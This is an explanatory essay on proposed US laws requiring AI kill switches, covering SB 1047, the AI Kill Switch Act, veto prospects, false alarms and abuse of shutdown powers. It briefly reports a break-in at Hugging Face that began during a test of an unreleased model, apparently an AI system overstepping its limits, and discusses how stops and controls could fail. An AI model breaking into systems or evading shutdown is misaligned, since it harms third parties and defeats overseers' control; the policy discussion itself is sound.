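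In the United States, no law written for AI gives officials the power to halt a running system. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They would first have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order creating an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide, according to The Indian Express (2026). The panel must consider a kill switch, but the order does not require companies to build one.

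### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's official announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful AI systems would always have to be able to slow them down, suspend them or turn them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

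According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems whose training takes more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. If a company offers such a system to others, the system is covered only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If this revenue threshold applies to each model separately, a newly released model would not be covered at first. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

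The bill might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others, and the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack on another company still counts as part of a test, but even if it doesn't, the second exclusion might still apply because the model was unreleased.

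Congress also has two versions of an AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the other in the House on 24 September. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute develop guidelines for controlling AI agents.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Lieu wants Congress to pass his before its term ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. If his lapses, he would have to reintroduce it, but in more favourable circumstances, because Democrats won both chambers in November and he will join the House leadership.

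President Trump could still veto it. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for measures such as mandatory kill switches, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

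### Should the law require a switch?

The main argument for a mandate is that nobody can add a stop during an emergency. Perez's figures support this for vehicles and robots, which often lacked any means of stopping in time. Companies also have too little reason to build and use a stop if other people would bear most of the harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a required switch would let customers rely on controls they can verify rather than vendors' assurances.

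For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the switch largely exists already, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A mandate would require the developer to keep the switch working and let a public official order its use. That official may have to act before anyone fully understands the danger. In March 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. China grounded it on 11 March and the United States on 13 March.

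Opponents say the phrase "kill switch" misleadingly suggests a single button. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controls, so developers could have met it, but the other copies would have kept running.

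Supporters can reply that a partial stop is still worth having. Guccione accepts that a switch would not address every risk, and sees it as a minimum standard. Perez wants the law to go further and require every company that controls part of an agent's operation to have its own way to stop that part, under a plan agreed in advance. He also wants delays before certain irreversible actions, such as large payments, so that there is time to stop them. Perez's proposals answer the objection better than a single switch does, but they would require more companies to cooperate and would slow some legitimate work.

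False alarms are a serious problem because real emergencies are probably rare. Suppose one occurs every ten years, and a monitoring system detects 99% of emergencies but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary weeks. Over ten years, it would raise about five false alarms and one correct one. If an emergency would cause £10 billion of damage and a stop always prevented it, stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile as long as each stop cost less than about £1.6 billion. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns in ITPro that a switch triggered too aggressively could itself cause disruption and economic harm.

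Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. In 2014, staff at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem. The real cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers.

Requiring a second person to confirm the alarm would reduce unnecessary stops. Similarly, when a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. This helps with pranks, and one British train operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018. But at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train saw little response to their alarm, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A confirmation step therefore has to be quick, and people have to know that someone has received their warning. An official could also slow a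 system down while investigating, an option the Kill Switch Act includes.

The remaining objection is that the switch could be abused. Attackers might seize it or forge an order, and a government might use it against a company it dislikes. Digital signatures and separate control channels reduce the risk from attackers, but they do not protect against an official who misuses genuine authority.

Supporters can answer that the US government has already forced the withdrawal of two models without a specific law for this. Anthropic objected to the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. A good statute could therefore limit a power that officials already use.

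Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider a shutdown order, and the government would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company received an answer. The company could then go to court, but even if it won, the government might issue a new order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling as too broad, and the government replaced it with a second ban that had the same effect.

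Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for restarting the system. He recommends that each order state its reasons, disrupt other users as little as possible, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. If officials missed the deadline, however, the company could restart the system while the danger remained.
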